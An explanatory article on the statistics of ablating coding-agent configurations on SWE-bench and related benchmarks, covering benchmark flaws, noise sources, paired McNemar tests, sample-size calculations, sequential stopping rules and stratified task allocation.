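# Comparing AI Agent Configurations on a Limited Run Budget: Stratified Samples and Paired Ablations

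## Comparing agent configurations when runs are expensive

A coding agent is a language model running inside a program called the *harness*, or in many papers the scaffold, which supplies the instructions, tools and control loop. The model reads a description of a problem and picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the action and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its change to the code. A model, a harness and their settings together form a *configuration*, and people who build agents want to know which parts of a configuration improve results. They measure this on a benchmark, a fixed collection of automatically graded tasks. Each attempt at a task costs money, so researchers often try every version of an agent on one small set of tasks and hope that the differences they see are real. How reliable those differences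 are depends on how the researchers chose the tasks and compared the results.

The builders of a coding agent suspect that its search tool, which finds functions and classes in a large body of code, adds cost but little benefit. To check, they test the agent on real bug reports ("issues") from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. In one issue, the username validator in Django, a Python framework for building websites, accepts a name that ends with a line break. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of Django from before the repair, and it has to find the file validators.py and change the end of a pattern in two lines. Fixing this issue is one *task*. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a program grades the submitted fix by running tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with older tests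 that should still pass. The agent sees none of these tests, and it solves the task only if all of them pass.

A *run* is one attempt by one configuration at one task. For each issue on their list, the builders make one run with the search tool and one without it, then compare the two *resolution rates*, the shares of tasks solved. This is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and leaves the rest unchanged. Published ablations follow much the same design. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compares six sets of tools, including a bare command shell and a set with semantic search, over 11,700 runs with three models. Interfaces that had the model act by writing code kept task performance about the same and cut token cost by 56.3% (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill), so the resolution rate is not always the most important outcome.

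### SWE-bench and its offshoots

The Django task comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. A smaller version, Lite, was made to lower the cost of evaluation and has 300 tasks from 11 of those repositories. Lite is a sample of the simpler tasks, because it leaves out tasks with very short descriptions and tasks whose repair touches more than one file. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a human-validated subset of 500 tasks, selected from 1,699 that were each reviewed by three engineers. *SWE-Bench Pro*, by Deng, Da and colleagues, describes a separate, harder collection of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 of them.

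Verified became the usual benchmark for coding models, but OpenAI stopped endorsing it on February 23, 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. (Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5–10% the year before.) In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair under any other name fails. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original repair, or verbatim details of the issue, for some tasks. It concluded that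 gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure during training, and it recommended Pro instead.

OpenAI retracted that advice five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks and released a cleaned set of 642. The best system solves 99.4% of the cleaned set. Laboratories kept quoting the older scores with caveats. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to launch announcements with footnotes about memorisation. The research group Epoch AI still evaluates models on 484 of Verified's 500 tasks, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

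Researchers still run ablations on Verified, and they have some good reasons to. OpenAI's objection concerned the level of a frontier model's score, whereas an ablation measures the difference between two scores of the same model. Both versions of the agent fail a task with impossible tests, so the task wastes two runs but doesn't change the difference. The effect of memorised solutions partly cancels in the same way. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports how the scores of ten leading submissions on Verified change when contaminated tasks are removed. The scores of the seven that use Claude 4 models fall by 8% to 11% in relative terms, whichever harness they use. This is fairly reassuring, but on a score of 75% the gap between 8% and 11% is about two points, and many components improve the score by no more than that.

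Cancellation can fail when the ablated component is a search tool. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of the username-validator task, and the model produced both the fix and the file path. Because the model can locate the bug without searching, an ablation on this task would show no benefit from the tool, even if the tool were valuable on code outside the model's training data.

Habit and money explain the rest. The tasks come with working test environments and years of earlier results. *COMPAS* (2026) gives "practical cost" as its reason for using a 50-task subset of Verified, and *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) used 100 tasks to stay within a computing budget. The models in *Pairing Matters* were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the best configuration solved 63 of the 100 tasks, well short of the ceiling that is a problem with frontier models.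 Dan and colleagues argue that even their own nearly solved tasks are still useful for comparing harnesses on cost and time, provided that every task is solvable and correctly graded.

### What an ablation costs

The total cost is the number of tasks times the number of configurations, the number of repeats of each run, and the price per run. The price per run varies widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses the leaderboard's records to calculate a median of $163 for one pass over its 50 SWE-bench tasks, or $3.26 per run. At that price, an ablation with five configurations, such as the full agent and four versions with one component missing, costs the following:

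| Tasks | Runs, one per task and configuration | Cost | Cost with three runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | $815 | $2,445 |
| 100 | 500 | $1,630 | $4,890 |
| 500 | 2,500 | $8,150 | $24,450 |

The costs behind the median span a 400-fold range, from $0.08 per run with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. The 2,500 runs in the bottom row would cost $200 at one end and $80,000 at the other. These prices are from 2025 and early 2026, and they can change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. The cost per run also changes within an ablation, because the component under test affects how much the model reads and writes. In a comparison of harnesses by Dan and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A short pilot with every configuration is therefore a safer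 basis for a budget.

When the budget is tight, evaluators usually cut repeated runs first. Even the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with a budget of $40,000, ran each configuration only once per task, as Ndzomga notes, and used at most two harnesses per benchmark.

### Run noise and task-sampling noise

Suppose the agent with the search tool solves four more tasks in a hundred than the agent without it. Chance can produce a gap like this in two ways. One is *run noise*, which arises because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same configuration may solve the Django task on one run and fail it on the next. The other is *task-sampling noise*, which arises because the task list may happen to contain many bugs that a search tool is good at finding, and another list of the same length would have given a different result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*,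 calls these prediction noise and data noise, respectively.

The invented outcomes below show both, for six tasks and two runs of each configuration.

| Task | With search, run 1 | With search, run 2 | Without search, run 1 | Without search, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| B | solved | solved | failed | failed |
| C | solved | failed | failed | solved |
| D | failed | failed | failed | failed |
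| E | solved | solved | solved | failed |
| F | failed | failed | failed | solved |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the first runs, the agent solves four of the six tasks with the search tool and two without it. In the second runs it solves three either way, although only the model's random choices have changed. If the budget had covered only three tasks in the first runs, the tool would have led two to nothing on B, C and D, but tied two all on A, D and E. Tasks that one configuration solves and the other does not are *discordant*, and in the first runs these are B and C. In the second runs B comes out the same way and C reverses, a difference that a team with one run per task could not have seen.

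Both kinds of variation are much larger than the effect of a typical component. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 of their tasks and broke down the variance in outcomes. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the harness for 0.29%. They attributed the remaining 65.0% to variation from task to task and run to run. Each combination attempted each task only once, so that remainder mixes run noise with any tendency of particular tasks to suit particular combinations, and only repeated runs could separate the two.

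Repeating the same tasks averages out run noise but doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks. Adding new tasks reduces both, since each one also adds a run. With money for 500 runs per configuration, one run on each of 500 tasks is better than five runs on each of 100 if the aim is to learn about tasks in general, though the advantage can be slight. Wang compared two training checkpoints of one model on Verified and found that the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error of their difference as the randomness of single runs did. If the same held for two versions of an agent, the 100-task design would have a standard error about 5% larger than the 500-task design. Ablations also compare similar agents, so this result is a plausible guide to them, but measuring the ratio for particular agents requires repeated runs of those agents.

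### What the result should hold for

How much task-sampling noise matters depends on the question, and "does the search tool help?" can mean at least three things.

The comparison may concern only these exact 100 tasks, as when a company uses a fixed set of issues to check each new release of its agent. Because the set then includes every task of interest, there is no sampling error from the choice of tasks, and the only error left is noise between runs. Wang compares this with a driving theory test whose questions are public.

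A team may want to know which configuration does better on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified when it can afford to run only 100. The result then depends partly on which tasks are drawn, but less so as the sample covers more of the benchmark. If the team runs all 500, there is no task-sampling noise for this question.

The claim may instead be about similar bugs elsewhere, which is what most readers of a paper want to know. For this purpose, even the full 500 tasks are a sample. *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the latter has to allow for the selection of the questions. Error bars also don't account for the fact that Verified's tasks weren't drawn at random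 from the world's software. By Brand and Denain's count, nearly half come from Django, five repositories supply more than 80%, and an experienced engineer could finish around 90% in under an hour. Applying a result to a bank's private code therefore requires an argument about how similar that code is to the code in Verified.

All three readings also assume a fixed model. Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking of harnesses changed from one model to the next. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, so an ablation with one model may be only weak evidence of how much the search tool helps another.

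### Stratifying and pairing

To stratify a sample, the team sorts the benchmark's tasks into groups, or *strata*, usually one per repository, and draws a fixed number at random from each. A plain random draw of 100 tasks from Verified might contain 55 from Django or 37, and it would usually miss Flask, which has a single task. Fixed quotas remove this variation and can guarantee small repositories a place. But if small repositories get more than their share, the plain average over the sample no longer estimates the resolution rate on the whole benchmark, and the team has to weight the groups to recover it.

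In a paired comparison, every configuration attempts the same chosen tasks, and the analysis uses the *paired difference* on each task, which is one configuration's score minus the other's. Wang gives the example of two students, one who scores 50% on this year's exam and another who scores 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both students take the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. For the agents, tasks like A and D, which both versions solve or both fail, show no difference, so the comparison depends on the discordant tasks, which only one version solves. Pairing requires no extra runs, because the team has to run each configuration on some set of tasks anyway, but it doesn't reduce run noise.

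Stratifying and pairing partly overlap. Suppose Django's bugs are harder than those of other repositories, but the search tool raises the chance of success equally everywhere. Pairing already removes the difference in difficulty from the comparison, so stratifying by repository adds little precision. Stratifying helps a paired comparison when the tool's benefit varies between repositories, perhaps because search matters more in a sprawling codebase than in a compact one. Researchers seldom know before they start whether the benefit varies. They can, however, guess the number of discordant tasks and use it to calculate the *minimum detectable difference*, which is the smallest true difference that the design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. If the search tool is likely to add three points and the design can detect only ten, a 100-task ablation will probably be inconclusive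 and still cost $1,630.

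## Paired tests on shared tasks: a reanalysis of two leaderboards

Language model leaderboards use thousands of questions, far more than a 100-task ablation, but they often still can't separate neighbouring models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) used the question-by-question records of two public leaderboards to calculate how many questions each comparison would need to separate its two models. There were too few questions for 11 of 40 comparisons on the first leaderboard and 4 of 9 on the second.

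These records come from models answering exam-style questions without tools or a code repository, so the counts don't transfer to coding agents. The method does transfer, because each answer is right or wrong, just as a task is solved or failed, and all the models answered the same questions.

### Gaps too small for their benchmarks

The first leaderboard is the original Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models with downloadable weights. Kotawala compared five of them, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: science exam questions, sentence completion, pronoun puzzles and grade-school mathematics. Five models form ten pairs, so four benchmarks give 40 comparisons. The second leaderboard is for MMLU-Pro, a collection of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala took its ten highest-ranked models and compared each with the next one down.

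The criterion uses a significance level of 5%, meaning that a test finds a difference between two equally good models at most 5% of the time, and a power of 80%, meaning that it detects a true difference of a given size four times in five. For every pair, Kotawala calculated how many questions would give 80% power to detect a gap as large as the observed one, and counted the pair as unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. A resolved pair therefore needs a gap of at least 2.80 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for significance alone, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the gap.

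| Gap between the two models | Comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |

These benchmarks have between about 1,200 and 10,000 questions, which was enough to resolve every gap above five points but no gap of two points or less.

Kotawala counts a pair of models as unresolved when the benchmark has too few questions to detect their gap with 80% power, so an unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. For example, the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro differ by 0.86 points with a p-value of 0.008, which is the probability of a gap at least that large between equally good models. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes 13,086 questions, and MMLU-Pro has 12,032. By statistical significance alone, three of the nine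 pairs would be unresolved instead of four.

The number of questions a paired test needs depends on how often the two models disagree, as well as on the gap between their scores. The top two models on MMLU-Pro are successive versions from one family. They differ by 1.18 points, and exactly one of them is right on 364 questions. The fifth and sixth models come from different developers and differ by 1.88 points, but they disagree on 3,134 questions. The test needs 1,697 questions for the first pair and 5,787 for the second, even though the second pair has the larger gap. An ablation usually compares two versions of one agent, so it may be more like the first pair, unless run noise adds many disagreements.

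The counts of unresolved pairs are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the estimated correlation between the two models' scores. When Kotawala shifted every correlation by 0.10 in either direction, the count ranged from 9 to 12 on the first leaderboard and from 2 to 4 on the second. Correcting for the number of comparisons raises the first count from 11 to 14, and allowing for clusters of related questions raises the second from 4 to 6. Kotawala also concedes that, for a single pair, the required number of questions adds no information beyond the p-value. It is mainly useful for planning, when a team would enter the smallest difference worth detecting instead of an observed gap.

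### Why shared difficulty cancels

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the standard statement of the method for model evaluations. It recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall averages. A short calculation shows the gain in precision.

Let A be one configuration's score on a task, 1 for solved and 0 for failed, and let B be the other's. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. If a and b are the distances of the two scores from their means on some task, then the difference A − B lies a − b from its own mean, and the square of that is a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over all tasks gives

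Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The last term contains the covariance, the average of a times b, which is positive when the two configurations tend to succeed on the same tasks. Dividing this variance by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error of the overall difference. An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance, which would be right if the two configurations had attempted separate sets of tasks.

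Miller splits each score into the chance of success on that task and a random part that changes from run to run. The random parts of two configurations are independent, so the covariance comes only from the chances of success, which rise and fall together because a hard task is hard for both. Suppose the agent with the search tool solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time, while the agent without it solves them 80% and 20% of the time. The tasks differ in difficulty by 60 points, but the tool adds 10 points on both, so subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task removes the 60-point difference. The result still includes run noise and any variation in how much the tool helps from task to task.

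If the two scores have the same variance V and a correlation of r, the unpaired variance is 2V and the paired variance is 2V(1 − r). Pairing therefore divides the required number of tasks by 1/(1 − r). On Kotawala's 40 comparisons the median saving was a factor of 2.15, with the middle half between 1.60 and 2.75 and the extremes at 1.33 and 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis. The 2.15 is the gain over ignoring the pairing, not over Miller's advice.)

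Agents may gain less than this from pairing. In one of Miller's illustrations, the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs of the same configuration would then disagree on a third of the tasks on average, their scores would have a correlation of only one third, and pairing would save a factor of 1.5. Two versions of an agent with a more consistent model could gain much more. The correlation is easy to calculate from any earlier pair of runs with per-task results, so there is little reason to borrow a value from a leaderboard.

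### McNemar's test on 100 tasks

Suppose the coding agent attempts each of 100 tasks twice, once with the search tool and once without it. It solves 60 with the tool and 52 without.

| | Solved without search | Failed without search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with search | 46 | 14 | 60 |
| Failed with search | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The variances of the two scores are 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240 and 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.250. The covariance is the share of tasks that both solve minus the product of the two resolution rates, or 0.46 − 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.148. Without the covariance, the variance of the difference is 0.490 and the standard error is √(0.490/100), or 7.0 points. Subtracting twice the covariance lowers the variance to 0.194 and the standard error to 4.4 points. The paired variance also equals the share of discordant tasks minus the square of the difference in resolution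 rates, or 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.194.

The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, narrows from [−5.7, 21.7] points to [−0.6, 16.6] points but still includes zero.

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 20 discordant tasks. If the search tool made no difference, either version would be equally likely to do better on each of them. The p-value is therefore the probability that 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, 60,460 have six heads or fewer, and as many have six tails or fewer, so the p-value is 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576, or about 0.115.

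This is the exact version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the formulas for several others. The mid-p version gives half weight to the observed split. A split of exactly 14 to 6 in a given direction has a probability of 0.037, and subtracting this from the exact p-value leaves 0.078. The asymptotic version uses a normal curve instead of coin-toss probabilities. It divides the lead by the square root of the number of discordant tasks, here 8/√20 = 1.79, and looks up the p-value for that many standard errors. A "continuity correction" first reduces the lead by one.

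| Test | p-value for 14 against 6 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired comparison of 60% and 52% | 0.25 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.115 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.078 |
| McNemar, asymptotic | 0.074 |
| McNemar, asymptotic with continuity correction | 0.118 |

None of these p-values is below 0.05, so the builders can't rule out that the eight-point lead is luck. But if one of the six tasks had gone the other way, the split would have been 15 to 5, with an exact p-value of 0.041 and a mid-p of 0.027. The 80 tasks on which the versions agree don't affect the p-value, but they do affect the size of the benefit, which is 8 tasks in 100, not 8 in 20.

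### How many tasks a difference needs

The required number of tasks follows from the standard error. For a true difference d to reach significance in 80% of experiments, it has to be 1.96 standard errors wide to reach the threshold and another 0.84 to leave only a fifth of outcomes below it. With V now standing for the paired variance, this gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d² = 7.85 × V / d².

Solving for d gives the minimum detectable difference for a fixed number of tasks:

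d = 2.80 × √(V / n).

When the difference is small, V is nearly equal to the share of discordant tasks. If 20% of tasks are discordant, 100 tasks can detect a difference of 2.80 × √(0.20/100), or about 12.5 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 1,740 tasks. That is more than three times the size of SWE-bench Verified, and running both configurations on that many tasks would cost about $11,300 at the median price of $3.26 per run. Kotawala's criterion requires about 240 tasks for the example's eight-point gap.

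| | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable with 50 tasks | none | 17.7 points | 21.7 points |
| Detectable with 100 tasks | 8.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.3 points |
| Detectable with 500 tasks | 4.0 points | 5.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Tasks needed to detect 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,620 |

The first cell is empty because the formula gives 12.5 points there, and two configurations that disagree on 10% of tasks can't differ by more than 10 points. The table also shows why a component that adds two or three points is hard to confirm. Halving the difference quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it, so even all of Verified is too small unless the two versions rarely disagree.

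Miller's version of the formula separates out the run noise in V and divides it by the number of runs per task, so a team can calculate how much repeated runs would help. Its best-known result is that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, from which Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example behind this result miscalculates the paired variance. For two scores with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 1/9, but Miller's own formula gives 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727 questions. Neither number is a safe guide for agents, because the example assumes fractional scores with no run noise, and a single pass-or-fail run is much noisier.

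Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of models whose scores differed by 6 to 10 points, drawing 1,000 random samples of the calculated size from the real answers. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. The rate fell to about 70% with a fifth fewer questions and rose to nearly 90% with a fifth more.

Sample-size software can lead researchers to plan for too few tasks in a paired comparison. Suppose two configurations solve 65% and 60% of tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.30. The paired formula requires 1,028 tasks. A researcher who has only an unpaired calculator might multiply its answer by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing. Kotawala reports that Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G*Power and the R package pwr all give 736, which becomes 515 after the multiplication, half the correct number. The 736 figure includes the variance of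 only one configuration, but the difference between two configurations has variance from both, which is about twice as much when their resolution rates are similar. The Python package statsmodels includes both variances and gives 1,471, or 1,030 after the multiplication.

Kotawala's list may not be right for every program. The two-sample function in pwr includes both variances, so it should return about 1,470 per group for 65% and 60%, whereas 736 is the answer for comparing one configuration with a fixed score. Entering the same two percentages in another calculator shows which calculation it does. The researcher can multiply a result of about 1,470 by one minus the correlation, but has to double a result of about 736 first.

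### Choosing a test for a small sample

Fagerland and colleagues argue against using the exact test, which was the traditional advice for samples of 50 or 100 tasks. They calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and equal true success rates. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find a difference in close to 5% of such cases. The exact test did so in 2.0% on average, so it is stricter than necessary and misses true differences as a result. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. The asymptotic test averaged 4.3% but exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 points. To detect a 15-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed 113 pairs on average and the mid-p test 104.

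In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) makes the same recommendation for AI evaluations with 15 to 100 items and builds it into the evalstats software package. The evidence comes from simulations on artificial data and on small samples of real benchmark results. On the real results, the mid-p test had a false-positive rate of 3.2% and found 34% of the true differences, compared with 1.7% and 29% for the exact test. The mid-p test's false-positive rate reached 8.7% in the worst scenario, but each scenario had only 300 simulated experiments, so some of the excess is probably chance.

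Arawjo recommends calculating the interval around the difference with a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary task to each of the two discordant cells before calculating the standard error. In the example, it gives −1.0 to 16.7 points. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed tasks and measures how much the result varies. In the artificial data, the basic bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 tasks and 89% with 100. One reason is that if a small sample happens to contain no discordant tasks, every new sample drawn from it has a difference of zero, and the interval has no width. The basic bootstrap did better on samples from real benchmarks, with 83% at 15 tasks and 95% at 100, so the warning matters most for very small or lopsided samples. Kotawala tested the bootstrap with 500 questions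 and found it about as reliable as McNemar's test.

The choice of test can matter in large samples too. Two of Kotawala's models differ by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 sentence-completion questions. One model alone answered 295 questions correctly, and the other alone answered 249. The asymptotic p-value is 0.049 and the exact p-value is 0.054, so only the first falls below the usual 0.05 threshold. A researcher who sees both results before choosing a test can choose the conclusion, so the plan for an ablation should specify the test in advance.

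*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a power table that shows how little 45 tasks can detect. The benchmark tests whether an agent carries out an office request from someone with the right authority and refuses the same request from someone without it. Each comparison covers 45 tasks, each a pair of such requests, and the agent passes a task only if it gets both requests right. The paper runs every model with and without information about authority and compares the results using the exact McNemar test. The first three columns below come from the paper. The last converts its values to 100 tasks, which is possible because the test depends only on the discordant tasks.

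| Discordant | Smallest significant lead | Detectable difference with 45 pairs | Same number of discordant tasks among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | none | none | none |
| 6 | 6 | 12.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 8 | 18.5 points | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 10 | 26.6 points | 12.0 points |
| 30 | 12 | 33.3 points | 15.0 points |

With five discordant tasks, even a unanimous result has an exact p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, so the exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level however large the true effect is. The mid-p version halves this to 0.031, so it can. The last column agrees well with the simple formula, which gave 8.9, 12.5 and 15.3 points for 10, 20 and 30 discordant tasks in 100.

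Siu and colleagues could use so few scenarios because their effects were very large. Full information about authority raised the average pass rate from 5.8% to 49%. Forty-five pairs were barely enough to detect a smaller effect. For the model MiniMax M2.7, a list of permissions in one family of scenarios raised the pass rate by 17.8 points, with 12 discordant pairs in favour and 4 against. The exact p-value is 0.077, and the mid-p is 0.049.

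The authors also argue that when many pairs are discordant, a small observed difference means the effect is small or absent, not that the test lacks sensitivity. Their intervals don't support this. In another family, the model MiMo v2.5 Pro gained eight pairs and lost seven when labels showed the source of each message. That is a difference of 2.2 points, but the interval runs from −13 to 20. Little or no benefit fits the data best, but the interval also includes a benefit of 15 points.

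The two papers also disagree somewhat about what such a p-value refers to. Siu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the scenarios they wrote. Kotawala treats the questions as a sample from a larger population and holds that the gap on exactly these questions is a fixed number that needs no test. An agent's results vary from run to run, so a comparison on a fixed list of tasks still needs a test, and McNemar's test works here too. It is a little too cautious when a component helps on some tasks and hurts on others, because it counts that variation as noise.

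### Adding tasks until the result turns significant

All these calculations assume that the team fixed the number of tasks in advance. With a p-value of 0.078 after 100 tasks, the team will be tempted to run 50 more and test again. But they would have stopped if the first result had been significant, so a useless tool gets two chances to produce a false positive. If they tested such a tool after every 20 tasks up to 100, with a 5% threshold each time, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 14% by the usual normal approximation. That probability would approach 100% if they kept testing with no limit on the number of tasks.

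A stricter threshold solves the problem. If the team plans two looks, one halfway and one at the end, a threshold of about 2.9% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Sequential tests of this kind go back to Abraham Wald's work on quality control. Newer "anytime-valid" tests don't need a schedule, and *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a simple one to agents that revise their own instructions.

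The test is a betting game on the discordant tasks. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of its current money on the new version at each discordant task. A win for the new version multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The team accepts the new version if the money ever reaches 20 units. When the new version is no better, the game is at best fair, so the average amount can't exceed one unit. If more than one team in twenty reached 20 units and stopped there, the average would be above one, so the false-positive rate is at most 5% no matter when a team stops.

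In the example, 14 wins and 6 losses give 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5⁶, or about 4.6 units, well short of 20. A new version that won every discordant task would need eight wins to reach 20, but only six to pass the exact test with a fixed number of tasks.

ZayxShawn compared this betting rule with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems and other short questions, with 40 problems for deciding on changes and 120 fresh ones for checking the decisions. When no improvement was available, the common rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were no better on the fresh problems, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. The betting rule accepted almost no changes. When the experiment included one large improvement, the betting rule found it and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the common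 rule. But that improvement was worth more than 50 points, and a paired test with a fixed number of problems found it just as reliably.

Anytime-valid tests, which let a team stop at any point, need more questions than a fixed plan when the difference is small. In Kotawala's simulations of two pairs of models, a similar betting test needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many. On MMLU-Pro the requirement rose by a factor of 2.15, which left five of the nine pairs unresolved instead of four. The additional pair is the fifth and sixth models, whose requirement rises from 5,787 questions to about 12,440, slightly more than the benchmark has. A team that can name the smallest difference it cares about will usually do better to fix the number of tasks, and anytime-valid tests are more useful when the effect could be very large.

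*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that stops collecting data when the estimate is precise enough. The justification is that Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and the prior assumptions, whatever rule ended the collection. This doesn't guarantee a 5% false-positive rate, but a rule based on precision is less open to abuse than one based on significance, because the width of the interval depends only weakly on which version is ahead. The method also requires running tasks in random order, since a team that ran all the Django tasks first and stopped early would learn mostly about Django.

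A team that cares only about a fixed list of tasks can get more data only by running those tasks again. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) describes a test for this case, in which every model repeats the whole benchmark and the test controls the error rate after each complete pass. Each complete pass is expensive for coding agents.

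## Dividing a sample among the twelve repositories of SWE-bench Verified

A team that can pay for only 100 of Verified's 500 tasks has to decide which 100 to run. The number of tasks varies widely across the benchmark's 12 repositories. Zhao and colleagues count 231 tasks from Django, 75 from the algebra package SymPy and 44 from the documentation tool Sphinx. The code checker Pylint has ten, the plotting library seaborn has two and the web framework Flask has one.

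### What a plain random draw can do

A simple random draw gives every task the same chance of selection, regardless of repository. It misses Pylint if all ten Pylint tasks fall among the 400 that the team leaves out. The probability is 400/500 for the first task, 399/499 for the second once the first is out, and so on. The product of the ten fractions is 0.105, so about one draw in ten contains no Pylint task. The same calculation gives 17% for Requests, which has eight tasks, 64% for seaborn and 80% for Flask. Only about one draw in twenty includes all 12 repositories.

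The large repositories always appear, but their numbers vary. SymPy should contribute 15 tasks and will usually contribute between 9 and 21.

Many researchers leave the repository shares to chance. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes drawing 100 tasks from a shuffled list, then comparing the sample's repository shares with the benchmark's. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) reports ablations on 50 randomly chosen tasks. A random sample of 50 includes no Pylint tasks about 35% of the time.

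### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

Neyman gave the classic argument for stratifying in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). Gini and Galvani had selected 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their averages matched the national ones, hoping that the districts would also be representative in other respects. Neyman showed that this works only under strong assumptions about how the matched characteristics relate to the one being studied. Random selection within strata doesn't require those assumptions. A hand-picked list of "typical" GitHub issues has the same weakness as the Italian sample.

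*Proportional allocation* gives each repository the same share of the sample as it has of the benchmark. A sample of 100 of the 500 tasks would include a fifth of each repository's tasks, which is 46.2 from Django, 0.4 from seaborn and 0.2 from Flask.

The team can handle these fractions in three ways. It can drop Flask and seaborn, which changes the estimated resolution rate by at most 0.6 points because they hold only three of the 500 tasks. It can merge them with Requests into one stratum of 11 tasks, with a share of 2.2. Or it can run all three Flask and seaborn tasks, as the table below assumes. Every other repository gets at least two tasks, because a single task gives no information about the spread within its stratum (Cochran, 1977, *Sampling Techniques*).

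The allocations must still be rounded to whole tasks. *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation* (Wright, 2014) gives a procedure for this that the United States also uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Each repository starts with its minimum. Every further task goes to the repository where it reduces the variance most, the one with the largest value of N_h S_h / √(k(k + 1)). Here N_h is the number of tasks in repository h, S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within it, and k is the number of tasks it has received so far. Ordinary rounding is usually nearly as good. In Wright's small example, with ten units to allocate, ordinary rounding raised the variance by 2.5%.

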